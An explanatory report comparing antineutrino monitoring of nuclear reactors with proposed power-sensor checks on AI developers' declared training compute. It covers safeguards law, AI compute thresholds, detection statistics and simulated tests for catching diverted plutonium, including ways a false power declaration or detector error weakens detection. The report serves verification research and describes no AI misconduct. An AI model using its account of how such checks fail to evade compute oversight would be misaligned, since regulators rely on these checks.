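# Checking declared AI training compute with an independent physical signal: the comparison with antineutrino monitoring of reactors

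## What is declared, what is measured and how the two are compared

A running nuclear reactor gives off antineutrinos, nearly undetectable particles that come from the decays following fission. Physicists can catch a few of them in a detector some tens of metres from the reactor core and compare the count with the one that the reactor's declared power and fuel should produce. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether measurements of electrical power and current could check, in the same way, what a data centre declares about the AI computation inside it. Both cases involve an operator, the party that runs the reactor or the data centre and makes a declaration about it, and an inspector, the outside party that checks the declaration. (AI papers usually call the inspector a "verifier".)

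### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those declarations through inspections and accounting, as Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues explain in *Colloquium* (2019), a review of neutrino detectors in nuclear security. The IAEA calls the whole system safeguards.

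Reactors get special attention because, while they run, some of the uranium in their fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can be used in a weapon. The operator therefore declares both the fuel and the power. The power history limits how much plutonium the reactor can have made, as Bowden notes in *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008). At a pressurised-water reactor, it also shows when someone could have removed fuel, since the fuel is accessible only while the reactor is off. In the practice Bowden describes, inspectors count the fuel assemblies and keep them under surveillance, but do not directly measure how much fissile material the assemblies contain.

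Inspections need a standard for how much missing plutonium an inspector should be able to notice, and how soon. For the amount, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which nobody can rule out making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. This figure allows for losses in processing and is not a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction.

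The second part rests on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components if it already had the necessary plants and had tested them. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside irradiated fuel. Together, the parts give the goal usually quoted for reactors, which is to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days, whether it is removed all at once or in a series of small amounts. In either case, the IAEA aims to provide "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and to deter states through the risk of early detection.

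### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, chips repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates outputs and the developer then trains it on the results.

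Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a total rather than a rate. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Twice as many chips would need half the time. A declared total is therefore implicitly a claim about how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed.

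Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the EU set its threshold "to capture the most advanced models" and puts the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

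The best-known American figure is the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations set by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it had already inspired the high thresholds in later US bills, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so state law sets the American thresholds.

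As of December 2026, compute thresholds are in force in the EU and California. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the EU's two thresholds. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold with good reason, since Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

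California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and developers must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has a threshold of the same size (DLA Piper, 2025) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LexBlog). The Illinois act also uses 10^26 and takes effect the same day, but its audit requirements begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). These will be the first annual independent compliance audits that any US law requires of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

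The developer supplies the compute figure. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, examining a finished model does not measure the computation used to train it.

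California requires even less on this point. The transparency report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers items such as release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessments, but it need not include a FLOP figure. The developer works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The statute addresses the checking problem in one provision, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, with the aim of making them verifiable by parties other than the developer.

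The FLOP thresholds are the closest equivalent in AI law to the significant quantity, but the similarity is loose. The 8 kg figure sets how much an inspector must be able to detect, while the EU and Californian thresholds only determine which developers have duties.

### Three meanings of undeclared compute

"Undeclared compute" can mean a training run larger than the operator declared, such as one that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations when the declaration gives 8 × 10^25. It can also mean training on machines that the operator declared to be doing inference, in which case the declared total may be correct but the declared kind of work is false. Or it can mean computation at a site that the operator never declared.

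The IAEA makes similar distinctions. In states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it aims to detect diversion of declared material at declared facilities, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. The second resembles training in place of declared inference, since the inspector knows the site but doubts how it is being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking that declared work was what the operator claimed, and from checking that the use of known data centres is fully accounted for.

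The separation matters because an instrument at a declared site gives no information about other sites. Bernstein and colleagues recount that Iraq's covert weapons programme, North Korea's refusal of some inspections and doubts about South Africa's programme led the IAEA to recognise that its existing measures gave an incomplete picture. In response, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 introduced satellite imagery, wider declarations and more access to sites. The search for undeclared reactors has also relied heavily on states' own intelligence. Most of the evidence on independent physical signals, for both reactors and AI, concerns the first two meanings, in which the site is known and the question is what happens there.

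### Testing a declaration

At a known site the check has four steps.

1. The operator makes its declaration. For a reactor this is the fuel and the power; for a data centre, the workloads and the amount of computation.
2. The inspector works out what the instrument should read if the declaration is true. This predicted measurement is the baseline.
3. The inspector takes the actual measurement.
4. The inspector compares the two and decides whether the gap is too large to put down to chance and known error. If it is, the test raises an alarm.

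This comparison is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the declaration is true, and the inspector rejects it only if the measurement differs from the baseline by more than a set amount, called the alarm threshold. This threshold is unrelated to the legal thresholds above. The test can wrongly flag an honest operator or miss undeclared activity. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and the detection rate is the share of cases with undeclared activity it flags.

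For example, a detector might be expected to record 10,000 counts in a month if the declaration is true. Counts of random events like these have a standard deviation close to the square root of the expected number, here 100, so the detector would record between 9,900 and 10,100 counts in about two-thirds of months when the declaration is true. If the inspector observes 9,750, the count is 250 low, or 2.5 standard deviations. With a true declaration, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time, which is the "two-sided" probability. An inspector who cared only about low counts would use the one-sided probability, about 0.6%.

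Whether a count of 9,750 sets off an alarm depends on the threshold, which the inspector should have chosen beforehand. The table gives three possible thresholds and the detection rate for each, assuming undeclared activity that lowers the average count by 2.5%, to 9,750.

| Alarm threshold | Counts that raise no alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Result for 9,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
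| 2 standard deviations | 9,800 to 10,200 | 4.6% | 69% | alarm |
| 2.58 standard deviations | 9,743 to 10,257 | 1% | 47% | no alarm |
| 3 standard deviations | 9,700 to 10,300 | 0.3% | 31% | no alarm |

With the same month of data, the inspector can reduce false alarms only by missing more real cases. Before running the test, the IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability for its material accounts at a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of false leads its staff must investigate. It is therefore hard to judge a test from its false-alarm rate or its detection rate alone.

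The 1.2% alone does not give the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on how often operators cheat and how likely such a count would be if this operator had cheated. Passing the test does not prove a declaration true either, because undeclared activity that shifted the average by only 50 counts would pass nearly every time.

Collecting more data makes a deficit easier to detect. Over four months the detector should record 40,000 counts, with a standard deviation of 200. The same 2.5% deficit is now 1,000 counts, or five standard deviations, and even the strictest threshold in the table would catch it about 98% of the time. But repeating the measurement averages out only random error and leaves systematic error unchanged.

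If the detector's efficiency is known only to within 1%, the baseline could be wrong by 1% too. In the one-month example, this raises the combined uncertainty from 100 counts to about 141 and reduces the shortfall of 250 counts from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.8. An honest operator would show a deviation at least that large about 8% of the time. Counting for years would not bring a 2.5% deficit past 2.5 standard deviations, because the 1% uncertainty in the baseline would remain. For small deviations, a more accurate baseline can therefore matter more than a larger detector or a longer measurement.

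### Why the signal has to be independent

If the measurement in step three came from the operator's own instruments, the inspector would be comparing two statements by the same party. Comprehensive safeguards agreements therefore give inspectors the right to make independent measurements of the nuclear material and check the calibration of instruments, as well as read the operator's records. The IAEA notes in its safeguards glossary that when the accounting records are false, inspectors can detect the diversion only by measuring the material and comparing the result with the declared value.

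A signal is independent if it reaches the inspector without passing through instruments or software that the operator controls. Antineutrinos meet this condition because they pass almost undisturbed through the reactor's walls and shielding into the inspector's own detector. Measuring them is also less intrusive for the operator. Bowden reported in 2008 that the IAEA was using a device at research reactors that needed access to the primary coolant loop, which carries heat away from the core.

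The usual records of what the chips in a data centre did come from the operator's software. Power draw and electrical current are physical side channels, by-products of computation that a sensor can measure from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues list such sensors among several possible ways to verify international rules on AI. Under their approach, the declared work should add up to the total that the sensors indicate. They add that the approach still has unsolved technical problems and that someone would have to manufacture and install the sensors. As with any detector on an operator's premises, an inspector would also need assurance that the sensor is in the right place, here on the right cable, and that nobody has tampered with it.

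Even when the measurement is independent, the inspector still computes the baseline from the declaration, using a rule that converts declared activity into an expected reading. For a reactor, the rule comes from nuclear physics and is the same whoever runs the plant. For a chip, it depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varies with the workload and the chip's settings.

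## What antineutrinos reveal about a reactor's power and fuel

### From fission to a count

Calculating the antineutrino count expected from a reactor's declared power and fuel starts with fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, usually of uranium or plutonium, into two fragments, releasing about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The fragments have too many neutrons to be stable, so each goes through about three beta decays on average. In each decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino, so one fission leads to about six antineutrinos. Most of the decaying nuclei last less than a minute, as Bernstein and colleagues note in their review, so the emission closely follows the fission rate.

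The number of antineutrinos a reactor emits can be calculated from its power. Each of the two reactors at San Onofre in California, where much of the experimental work took place, could produce 3.4 gigawatts (GW) of heat. At 200 MeV per fission, that takes about 10^20 fissions a second, which produce about 6 × 10^20 antineutrinos. Physicists usually round this to 10^21.

Almost nothing stops antineutrinos. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) calls their emission "practically unshieldable", and *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2009) puts absorption losses at zero even across the diameter of the Earth. Within about 500 m of a reactor, the number that reach a detector depends only on how many the reactor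 emits and the distance, falling with the square of the distance.

The same property makes antineutrinos hard to count. The usual detector is a tank of hydrogen-rich liquid. Very rarely, an antineutrino hits a proton (the nucleus of a hydrogen atom) and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart. This reaction, called inverse beta decay, requires an antineutrino of at least 1.8 MeV, which excludes about three-quarters of those a reactor emits. At 25 m from a San Onofre core, nearly 10^22 antineutrinos cross each square metre in a day. Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues calculated in *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors* that about 3,800 of them a day would react in the 0.64 tonnes of liquid in SONGS1, their detector there.

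The liquid is a scintillator, a material that gives off light when a charged particle passes through it. The positron produces a flash almost at once. The neutron drifts until a nucleus captures it and releases gamma rays, which produce a second flash. Designers often add a little gadolinium, which captures neutrons readily. In SONGS1 it shortened the average time before capture from about 200 microseconds to 28 and raised the energy released from 2.2 MeV to about 8 MeV. Two flashes of the right energies, a few tens of microseconds apart, are the sign of an antineutrino.

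Many reactions do not produce a usable pair. Bowden and colleagues estimated that in SONGS1, 55% of the positrons and 40% of the neutrons would fall within the accepted energy ranges, 59% of pairs would meet the timing requirements and avoid the moments when the electronics could not record, and 83% would occur in the usable part of the tank. Multiplying these fractions gives 10.7% of reactions, or about 407 counts a day.

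### Power and fuel in one count

Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 split into different fragments. Both isotopes lead to about the same number of antineutrinos per fission, but more of those from uranium-235 have enough energy to be detected. The table gives the values that Bernstein and colleagues use for the four isotopes that matter, with each one's share of fissions in a simulated commercial reactor. The detectable signal is the chance that an antineutrino reacts with a proton, expressed as an area and summed over all the antineutrinos from one fission.

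| Isotope | Detectable signal per fission (10^-43 cm²) | Energy per fission (MeV) | Share of fissions, start of cycle | Share of fissions, end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 6.38 | 201.7 | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Plutonium-239 | 4.18 | 210.0 | 16.2% | 39.7% |
| Uranium-238 | 8.89 | 205.0 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Plutonium-241 | 5.76 | 212.4 | 2.7% | 10.2% |

A fission of uranium-235 gives about 1.5 times the signal of a fission of plutonium-239. Plutonium also releases slightly more energy per fission, so the reactor needs fewer fissions for the same power. Over a fuel cycle, the 12 to 24 months between refuellings, the reactor uses up uranium-235 and builds up plutonium. With the shares in the table, the signal at constant power falls by about 9% from the start of the cycle to the end. Simulations of other cycles give 10 to 12%. Physicists call this the burnup effect, after "burnup",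 the energy the fuel has already produced.

Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel*, write the count rate as

N(t) = γ P(t) (1 + k(t))

Here N(t) is the rate of detected antineutrinos at time t and P(t) is the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces. The factor k(t) describes the fuel and goes from zero at the start of a cycle to about −0.1 at the end. The constant γ covers everything that stays fixed, such as the number of protons in the detector, its distance from the core and the share of reactions it detects.

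γ is hard to calculate accurately. The SONGS1 team knew the 24.5-metre distance to the centre of the core only to within a metre, which alone makes the expected flux uncertain by 8%. They knew the mass of liquid only to within about 10%. Together, these make the number of reactions uncertain by 12%, which is more than the whole burnup effect. But when the team compared the detector's counts with earlier ones, γ cancelled out, as long as the detector's response stayed steady.

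The antineutrino count depends on both the reactor's power and its fuel. Suppose a detector records 460 antineutrinos a day at the start of a cycle and 437 a day some months later, a fall of 5%. The reactor may have run at full power for about half its cycle, changing the fuel, or its power may be 5% lower, with fuel that has barely changed. A rise in power can also cancel the effect of a change in the fuel on the count. A test for missing plutonium that takes only the count rate from the detector therefore needs a power figure from another source.

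The effects of power and fuel on the antineutrino rate are easier to separate over short periods, because the fuel changes slowly. In *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors*, Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2007) calculated that burnup at San Onofre never changes the rate by more than about 0.65% in 30 days. A 20% drop overnight must therefore come from a change in power.

### False counts and a second reactor

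Antineutrinos from natural sources hardly matter at this distance. Helz, Barrowes and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification*, calculated that 25 m from a reactor slightly more powerful than those at San Onofre, the reactor's antineutrinos outnumber those from the Earth's radioactivity and distant supernovae by about 10^7 to one. The natural sources stay below 1% of the reactor's count out to 20 km. At San Onofre, the concrete between the core and the detector absorbs practically all of the reactor's neutrons and gamma rays, so they are not a problem either.

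Cosmic rays are a much bigger problem. They produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron that penetrate deep into the ground and can knock fast neutrons out of nearby nuclei. A neutron that enters the detector can strike a proton, producing one flash, and then be captured, producing a second after the same delay as for an antineutrino. According to Helz and colleagues, false counts can reach ten times the largest possible reactor signal without shielding or event selection, and can fall to about half the signal with both. Natural radioactivity adds pairs of unrelated flashes that happen to come close together.

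The SONGS1 team first shielded the detector by putting it in a gallery about 10 m underground, which cut muons by a factor of seven. They surrounded it with a half-metre-thick wall of water and polyethylene, which in their simulation reduced fast neutrons 25-fold and gamma rays tenfold. Panels outside the wall detected passing muons on five sides, and the team discarded any pair that began within 100 microseconds of a detected muon. This removed all but 0.7% of the false pairs caused by those muons.

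The detector recorded about 1.4 million successive pairs of flashes an hour, of which a little over 4,300 a day met the requirements on energy and timing. Most of these were still chance pairs. The team could not identify the chance pairs individually, but they could estimate how many there were, because the delays between flashes cluster around 28 microseconds in true pairs and spread over milliseconds in chance pairs. Subtracting this estimate left 564 pairs a day with the reactor at full power.

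The 564 pairs a day still included pairs from fast neutrons. Their number depends so much on the surroundings that Bowden and colleagues preferred to measure it, which they could do only when the reactor shut down for refuelling, about once every 18 months. With the reactor off, they counted 105 pairs a day. Subtracting these left a reactor signal of 459 ± 16 pairs a day, which agreed with the prediction of 407 ± 75.

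The subtraction works only if the background is the same whether the reactor is on or off, and ordinary work at the plant can change the background. In November 2005, staff moved a neutron source in the gallery closer to the detector, from 25 m away to 20 m. The detector then recorded 550 more single flashes a day that resembled a neutron capture. The team had to check whether the number of pairs had also risen. It had not, so the antineutrino count was unaffected.

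A second reactor on the site also emits antineutrinos, and neither shielding nor selection can remove them. San Onofre's other reactor stood 149 m from the detector and supplied about 3% of the antineutrinos there, or roughly 10 counts a day. As long as it runs steadily, subtracting the background also removes its share. If it shuts down, the count falls by about 2%, as much as four months of burnup in the nearer reactor would cause, so an inspector has to know what both reactors are doing. The background was measured during two weeks in April 2006 when both happened to be off.

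### Measurements at Rovno and San Onofre

In 1978, the Soviet physicists Borovoi and Mikaelyan proposed monitoring reactors with antineutrinos. Their colleagues tried it in the 1980s at the Rovno plant in Ukraine, with a detector 18 m below the core of a 1.4 GW reactor. According to the 2009 survey by Bernstein and colleagues, the detector recorded 909 antineutrino-like events a day with the reactor on and 149 with it off, so about 760 a day came from the reactor. The reactor was less than half as powerful as the one SONGS1 monitored, but the daily count was well above SONGS1's because the detector was closer and picked up about 30% of the antineutrino reactions inside it.

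The Rovno group measured the reactor's power to within 2%. They also saw the antineutrino count fall by 5 to 7% as the fuel burned, in line with a simulation of the core.

The Rovno researchers also measured the antineutrinos' energies. Uranium-235 produces more high-energy antineutrinos than plutonium-239, so the energy spectrum changes with the fuel in a way that a change in power cannot produce. From this change they calculated that the reactor had consumed 521 kg of fissile material over the cycle, compared with 525 ± 14 kg calculated from its power records. The two figures agree closely, but the survey found no stated uncertainty for the antineutrino figure, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement was luck. Measuring a spectrum also takes far more data than a simple count. To measure the fissile plutonium in a core to within 10% without information from the operator, an inspector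 would need about a million events, which would take around 1,300 days at Rovno's rate.

The American team built SONGS1 to test whether a simple detector could monitor a reactor unattended. It ran for months at a time without anyone touching it and sent its results over a telephone line.

Bernstein and colleagues first looked at how quickly they could detect a shutdown from antineutrino counts, since that is when someone could remove fuel. The hourly counts with the reactor on and off overlapped, so a single count could not show which state the reactor was in. Each hour, they calculated the ratio of the new count's probability at full power to its probability at zero power, and added the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. They judged the reactor to be on if the total crossed an upper limit and off if it crossed a lower one. They set the limits for a 1% chance of a false alarm and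 a 1% chance of a miss. The test detected a shutdown after about five hours, and a rise from 80% to 100% power after about twelve.

The measurement was less precise for steady operation. The weekly count varied by 3% relative to the average of the previous four weeks, and the daily count by about 8%. Almost all of this was the random scatter expected in counts of this size, since, according to the operator's records, the power stayed constant to within 0.5%. A real 3% change in power lasting only a week would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

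Bowden and colleagues used a longer run of 18 months, from 2005 and 2006, to see the fuel change. They took data from only three of the detector's four cells because the fourth had an unstable calibration. The run covered the last seven months of one fuel cycle, the refuelling, and the first six months of the next cycle. The operator replaced about a third of the fuel, removing roughly 250 kg of plutonium-239 and adding about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235. When the reactor restarted, the rate was about 35 counts a day higher.

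The team then joined the two part-cycles as if they were one and found that the antineutrino count fell by about 10%, which matched their simulation well. The detector's efficiency had drifted by only about 1%, too little to cause the fall. Joining the data assumed that the two cycles were alike, which is reasonable for a reactor that has been through many. The team also relied on the operator for the power history. The result therefore showed that the count tracks changes in the fuel when the power is known, but left open whether an inspector could establish both from the count alone.

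### Above ground and after shutdown

Many reactors have an underground gallery like the one at San Onofre, but an inspector would have more choice of location if the detector could stand on the surface. A surface detector has little protection from cosmic rays. Even with some cover, a detector at a small reactor can record far more false counts than antineutrinos. Bernstein and colleagues describe Nucifer, a French detector that stood 7 m from a 70-megawatt research reactor. It recorded almost 300 antineutrinos a day, with about four false counts for each one, but could still follow the reactor's power. PROSPECT, a four-tonne American detector with almost no cover, later reached about one false count per antineutrino at a research reactor.

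ROADSTR, the prototype that Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues described in 2025, is much smaller. It contains 60 kg of solid plastic scintillator in 36 bars, instead of the flammable liquid used in SONGS1. The plastic contains lithium-6, which releases energy in a very small space when it captures a neutron, so the detector can locate the capture more precisely than it could with gadolinium. The shape of the light pulse also helps distinguish a positron from a proton struck by a fast neutron.

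The team measured ROADSTR's background above ground for 43 days and simulated the signal it would receive 25 m from a 2.9 GW reactor. Using only the timing and position of the flashes, they expected about 70 antineutrinos and more than 9,300 false counts a day. Adding selection by pulse shape reduced these to 63 antineutrinos and 673 false counts, and also checking how the energy was spread among the bars reduced them to 52 and 356. They estimated that, with all these selections, about three days of data with the reactor on and three with it off would be enough to tell the two states apart.

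SONGS1 did this in hours, but it had ten times the mass and sat under 10 m of earth and concrete. The ROADSTR estimate may also be slightly optimistic, because the simulation used only the antineutrino spectrum of uranium-235, and the fuel mixture in a power reactor gives a weaker signal. The team plans a detector about five times larger.

A reactor still emits some antineutrinos after it shuts down, because a few fission products decay slowly. Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues (2025), in *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel*, measured these antineutrinos at the Chooz plant in France, where the Double Chooz experiment had a large underground detector about 400 m from two reactors. In 17.2 days of data with both reactors off, they found 106 ± 18 antineutrinos in the energy range where they expected the signal, compared with a prediction of 88 ± 7. They calculated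 that a little over half came from fuel still in the cores and the rest from spent fuel in the storage pools.

The antineutrino signal that remains after shutdown is too small to affect a test of whether a reactor is running. At Chooz it was about six counts a day, compared with about 900 with both reactors at full power. The calculated signal from a spent fuel assembly drops tenfold within about ten minutes of shutdown and a hundredfold within about 15 hours. Checking the contents of a storage pool by its antineutrinos would be much harder. Measuring the remaining signal at Chooz required a detector many times the size of SONGS1, deeper underground, and a period when both reactors happened to be off.

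## Testing a reactor's antineutrino count against its declared fuel

At San Onofre, the antineutrino count followed changes in the fuel as long as the power was known. An inspector would also need to determine from the count whether the core contains the fuel the operator declared. SONGS1 gives a first idea of how large a difference would be detectable. In their survey of nuclear security applications, Bernstein and colleagues report that about four months of SONGS1 data at constant, known power were enough to detect the reactor using up 500 kg of uranium-235 and producing about 80 kg of plutonium.

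### Comparing a predicted curve with a measured one

In *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*, Bulaevskaya and Bernstein (2010) designed a formal test and estimated its performance by simulation, using a model of a San Onofre core. In their scenario, ten fresh uranium assemblies replace ten partly used fuel assemblies at the start of a cycle. The core therefore starts with 152 kg of plutonium-239, 73 kg less than the declared 225 kg. Since uranium-235 gives more detectable antineutrinos per fission than plutonium-239, the altered core produces a higher count than the declared one would at the same power.

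The inspector gets the baseline from a reactor simulation program called ORIGEN. ORIGEN uses the declared power and the declared starting mass of each isotope to calculate each isotope's fission rate over the cycle. From these rates, the inspector calculates how many antineutrinos the core should emit and how many the detector should count. The result is a curve of expected daily counts. For a detector like SONGS1, it falls from about 375 at the start of the cycle to about 335 at the end.

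For a pressurised-water reactor with ordinary uranium fuel, a quadratic describes this curve well:

N(t) = b₀ + b₁(t − t̄) + b₂(t − t̄)²

Here t is the day of the cycle and t̄ is the average of the days on which the inspector has data. The coefficient b₀ is the level of the count in the middle of the measuring period, b₁ is its slope there and b₂ describes how the curve bends. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein measure time from the middle of the period because t and t² are highly correlated when time is measured from the start, which makes it hard to estimate their coefficients separately.

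The test then has four steps.

1. The inspector fits the quadratic to the predicted counts, after adding a random error of 1% to each one to allow for errors in the reactor simulation.
2. The inspector fits the same kind of quadratic to the measured counts.
3. For each of the three coefficients, the inspector takes the difference between the measured and predicted values and divides it by their combined standard error, √(SE²measured + SE²predicted).
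4. The inspector converts each result into a two-sided probability and raises an alarm if at least one of the differences is significant.

Making three comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. If they were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would raise an alarm in about 14% of honest cases. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein corrected for this with the false discovery rate procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, and confirmed with simulated honest cycles that the overall rate stayed very close to 5%.

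They then tried the test on 100,000 simulated pairs of curves. With 90 days of data at SONGS1's rate of 375 counts a day, it detected the missing 73 kg only 34% of the time. The total was about 34,000 counts, with a random error of 0.54%. With five times as many counts, or roughly 2,000 a day, the random error fell to 0.24% and the detection rate rose to 95%.

The main result, 73 kg in 90 days with 95% probability, therefore requires a better detector than SONGS1. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein calculated that a tonne of scintillator at the same distance would be enough if it recorded 30% of the antineutrino reactions, compared with SONGS1's 11%. They also assumed negligible background, although at SONGS1 it was almost a quarter of the signal. Both requirements now look achievable. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-tonne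 physics detector called NEOS, in an underground position similar to SONGS1's, that recorded about 2,000 antineutrinos a day, with one false count for every 20 antineutrinos.

The false-alarm rate is harder to accept. If inspectors tested 100 correctly declared reactors every 90 days, a 5% rate would give them about 20 false alarms a year to investigate. The 1% rate that the IAEA typically allows in its material accounts would give about four, but would also lower the detection rate.

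### When the declared power or the detector is slightly wrong

The predicted curve depends on the declared power as much as on the declared fuel. If the declared power is 1% higher than the true power, the whole prediction is about 1% too high, which brings it close to the count from the altered core. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein found that this cut the detection rate over the first 90 days from 95% to 23%. A 1% shift is about four times the random error over that period.

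Measuring for longer helps, because the false prediction and the count from the altered core diverge later in the cycle. The detection rate recovers to 56% over 250 days and to at least 99% over a full cycle of 500 days. Both periods are much longer than the 90 days within which the IAEA hopes to detect a diversion.

An accidental detector error can do even more damage. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein simulated a detector that counted 1% fewer antineutrinos than the inspector believed. With the false-alarm rate still held at 5%, the detection rate over 90 days fell to 0.4%. The undercount moved the altered core's count close to the prediction and the unaltered core's count away from it, so an honest operator was more likely to cause an alarm than a dishonest one. Experiments have measured absolute antineutrino rates only to within about 3%, so directly comparing predicted and measured counts is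 not reliable enough.

The paper tests two corrections. In the first, the inspector adjusts the data so that the predicted and measured counts agree over the first 20 days, then tests only the counts after that. This removes the detector error but also much of the evidence, because it assumes that nothing is wrong during those 20 days. The detection rate was 12% after 90 days and 96% after 250 days.

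In the second solution, the inspector replaces the simulated baseline with the curve measured in an earlier cycle. Any constant detector error is then the same in both curves, and the detection rate returns to 95% in 90 days. This solution is better, but inspectors must already know that the earlier cycle was normal, and the later cycle must use similar fuel.

The table gives the detection rates for the missing 73 kg at about 2,000 counts a day and a 5% false-alarm rate. A dash means the authors gave no figure.

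| Days of data, from the start of the cycle | No errors | Declared power 1% too high | Detector 1% low, uncorrected | Detector 1% low, corrected over first 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | – | – | – |
| 90 | 95% | 23% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 180 | – | – | – | 62% |
| 250 | 99% | 56% | – | 96% |
| 500 | 99.99% | at least 99% | – | – |

Bulaevskaya and Bernstein regard false power declarations as a serious concern, but note that a false figure would at least have to fit data the inspector collects independently, which constrains operators more than current practice does.

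### Testing the shape of the curve

Another way to deal with a false power figure is to test only how the count changes and ignore its level. Bernstein, Bowden and Erickson (2016), in *Reactors as a source of antineutrinos*, did this for mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium from the start. Some reactors in Europe and Japan use it. MOX deserves special attention from inspectors because its plutonium has already been chemically separated, so nobody would need to extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel.

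The fuel mixture affects how the antineutrino count changes during a reactor cycle. The count falls in a uranium core but rises in an all-MOX core, as plutonium-241 builds up and contributes a signal close to that of uranium-235. With about 75% MOX, the count hardly changes.

The paper divides each day's count by the count at the start of the cycle. If the declared power is wrong by the same percentage throughout, the error cancels. An operator could still declare a power that varied, but the paper argues that the variation would look suspicious.

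The simulated detector weighed five tonnes and stood 25 m from a 3,200-megawatt reactor, with a background equal to a quarter of the signal. The test had to distinguish the declared fuel from the true fuel in at least 90% of trials, at a 5% significance level. It took 80 days to tell a core with 25% mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from one with none, and 150 days to tell 25% from 33%. The test could not distinguish 75% from 100% within a 500-day cycle, because the antineutrino count curves for the two cores cross and the statistical method works best when one stays above the other.

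Helz and colleagues reduced the shape of the curve to one number. They split the measuring period into two equal halves and defined

ξ = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − Y)

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts in the first and second halves and Y is the background expected over the whole period. A steady background adds equally to both halves, so it cancels in the numerator, and subtracting Y removes it from the denominator. With 61,000 counts in the first half, 59,000 in the second and an expected background of 20,000, ξ is 2,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.02. If the detector misses a constant share of the antineutrinos, ξ stays the same on average, and a constant percentage error in the declared power has almost no effect on it either.

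The inspector calculates ξ from the declaration and from the measured counts, then works out how far apart they are in standard deviations:

z = (ξ measured − ξ declared) / σ

Here σ is the uncertainty in the declared value, including the random scatter expected in the counts. In Helz and colleagues' worked example, the operator of a 3,565 MW reactor declares that MOX supplies 25% of the power. The true share is 22%, because the operator has diverted 12% of the MOX, containing about 120 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, and loaded uranium fuel instead. A five-tonne detector 25 m away collects data for 540 days and records 40% of the antineutrino reactions. In the simulated run, z was 2.45, which corresponds to a two-sided probability of about 0.014.

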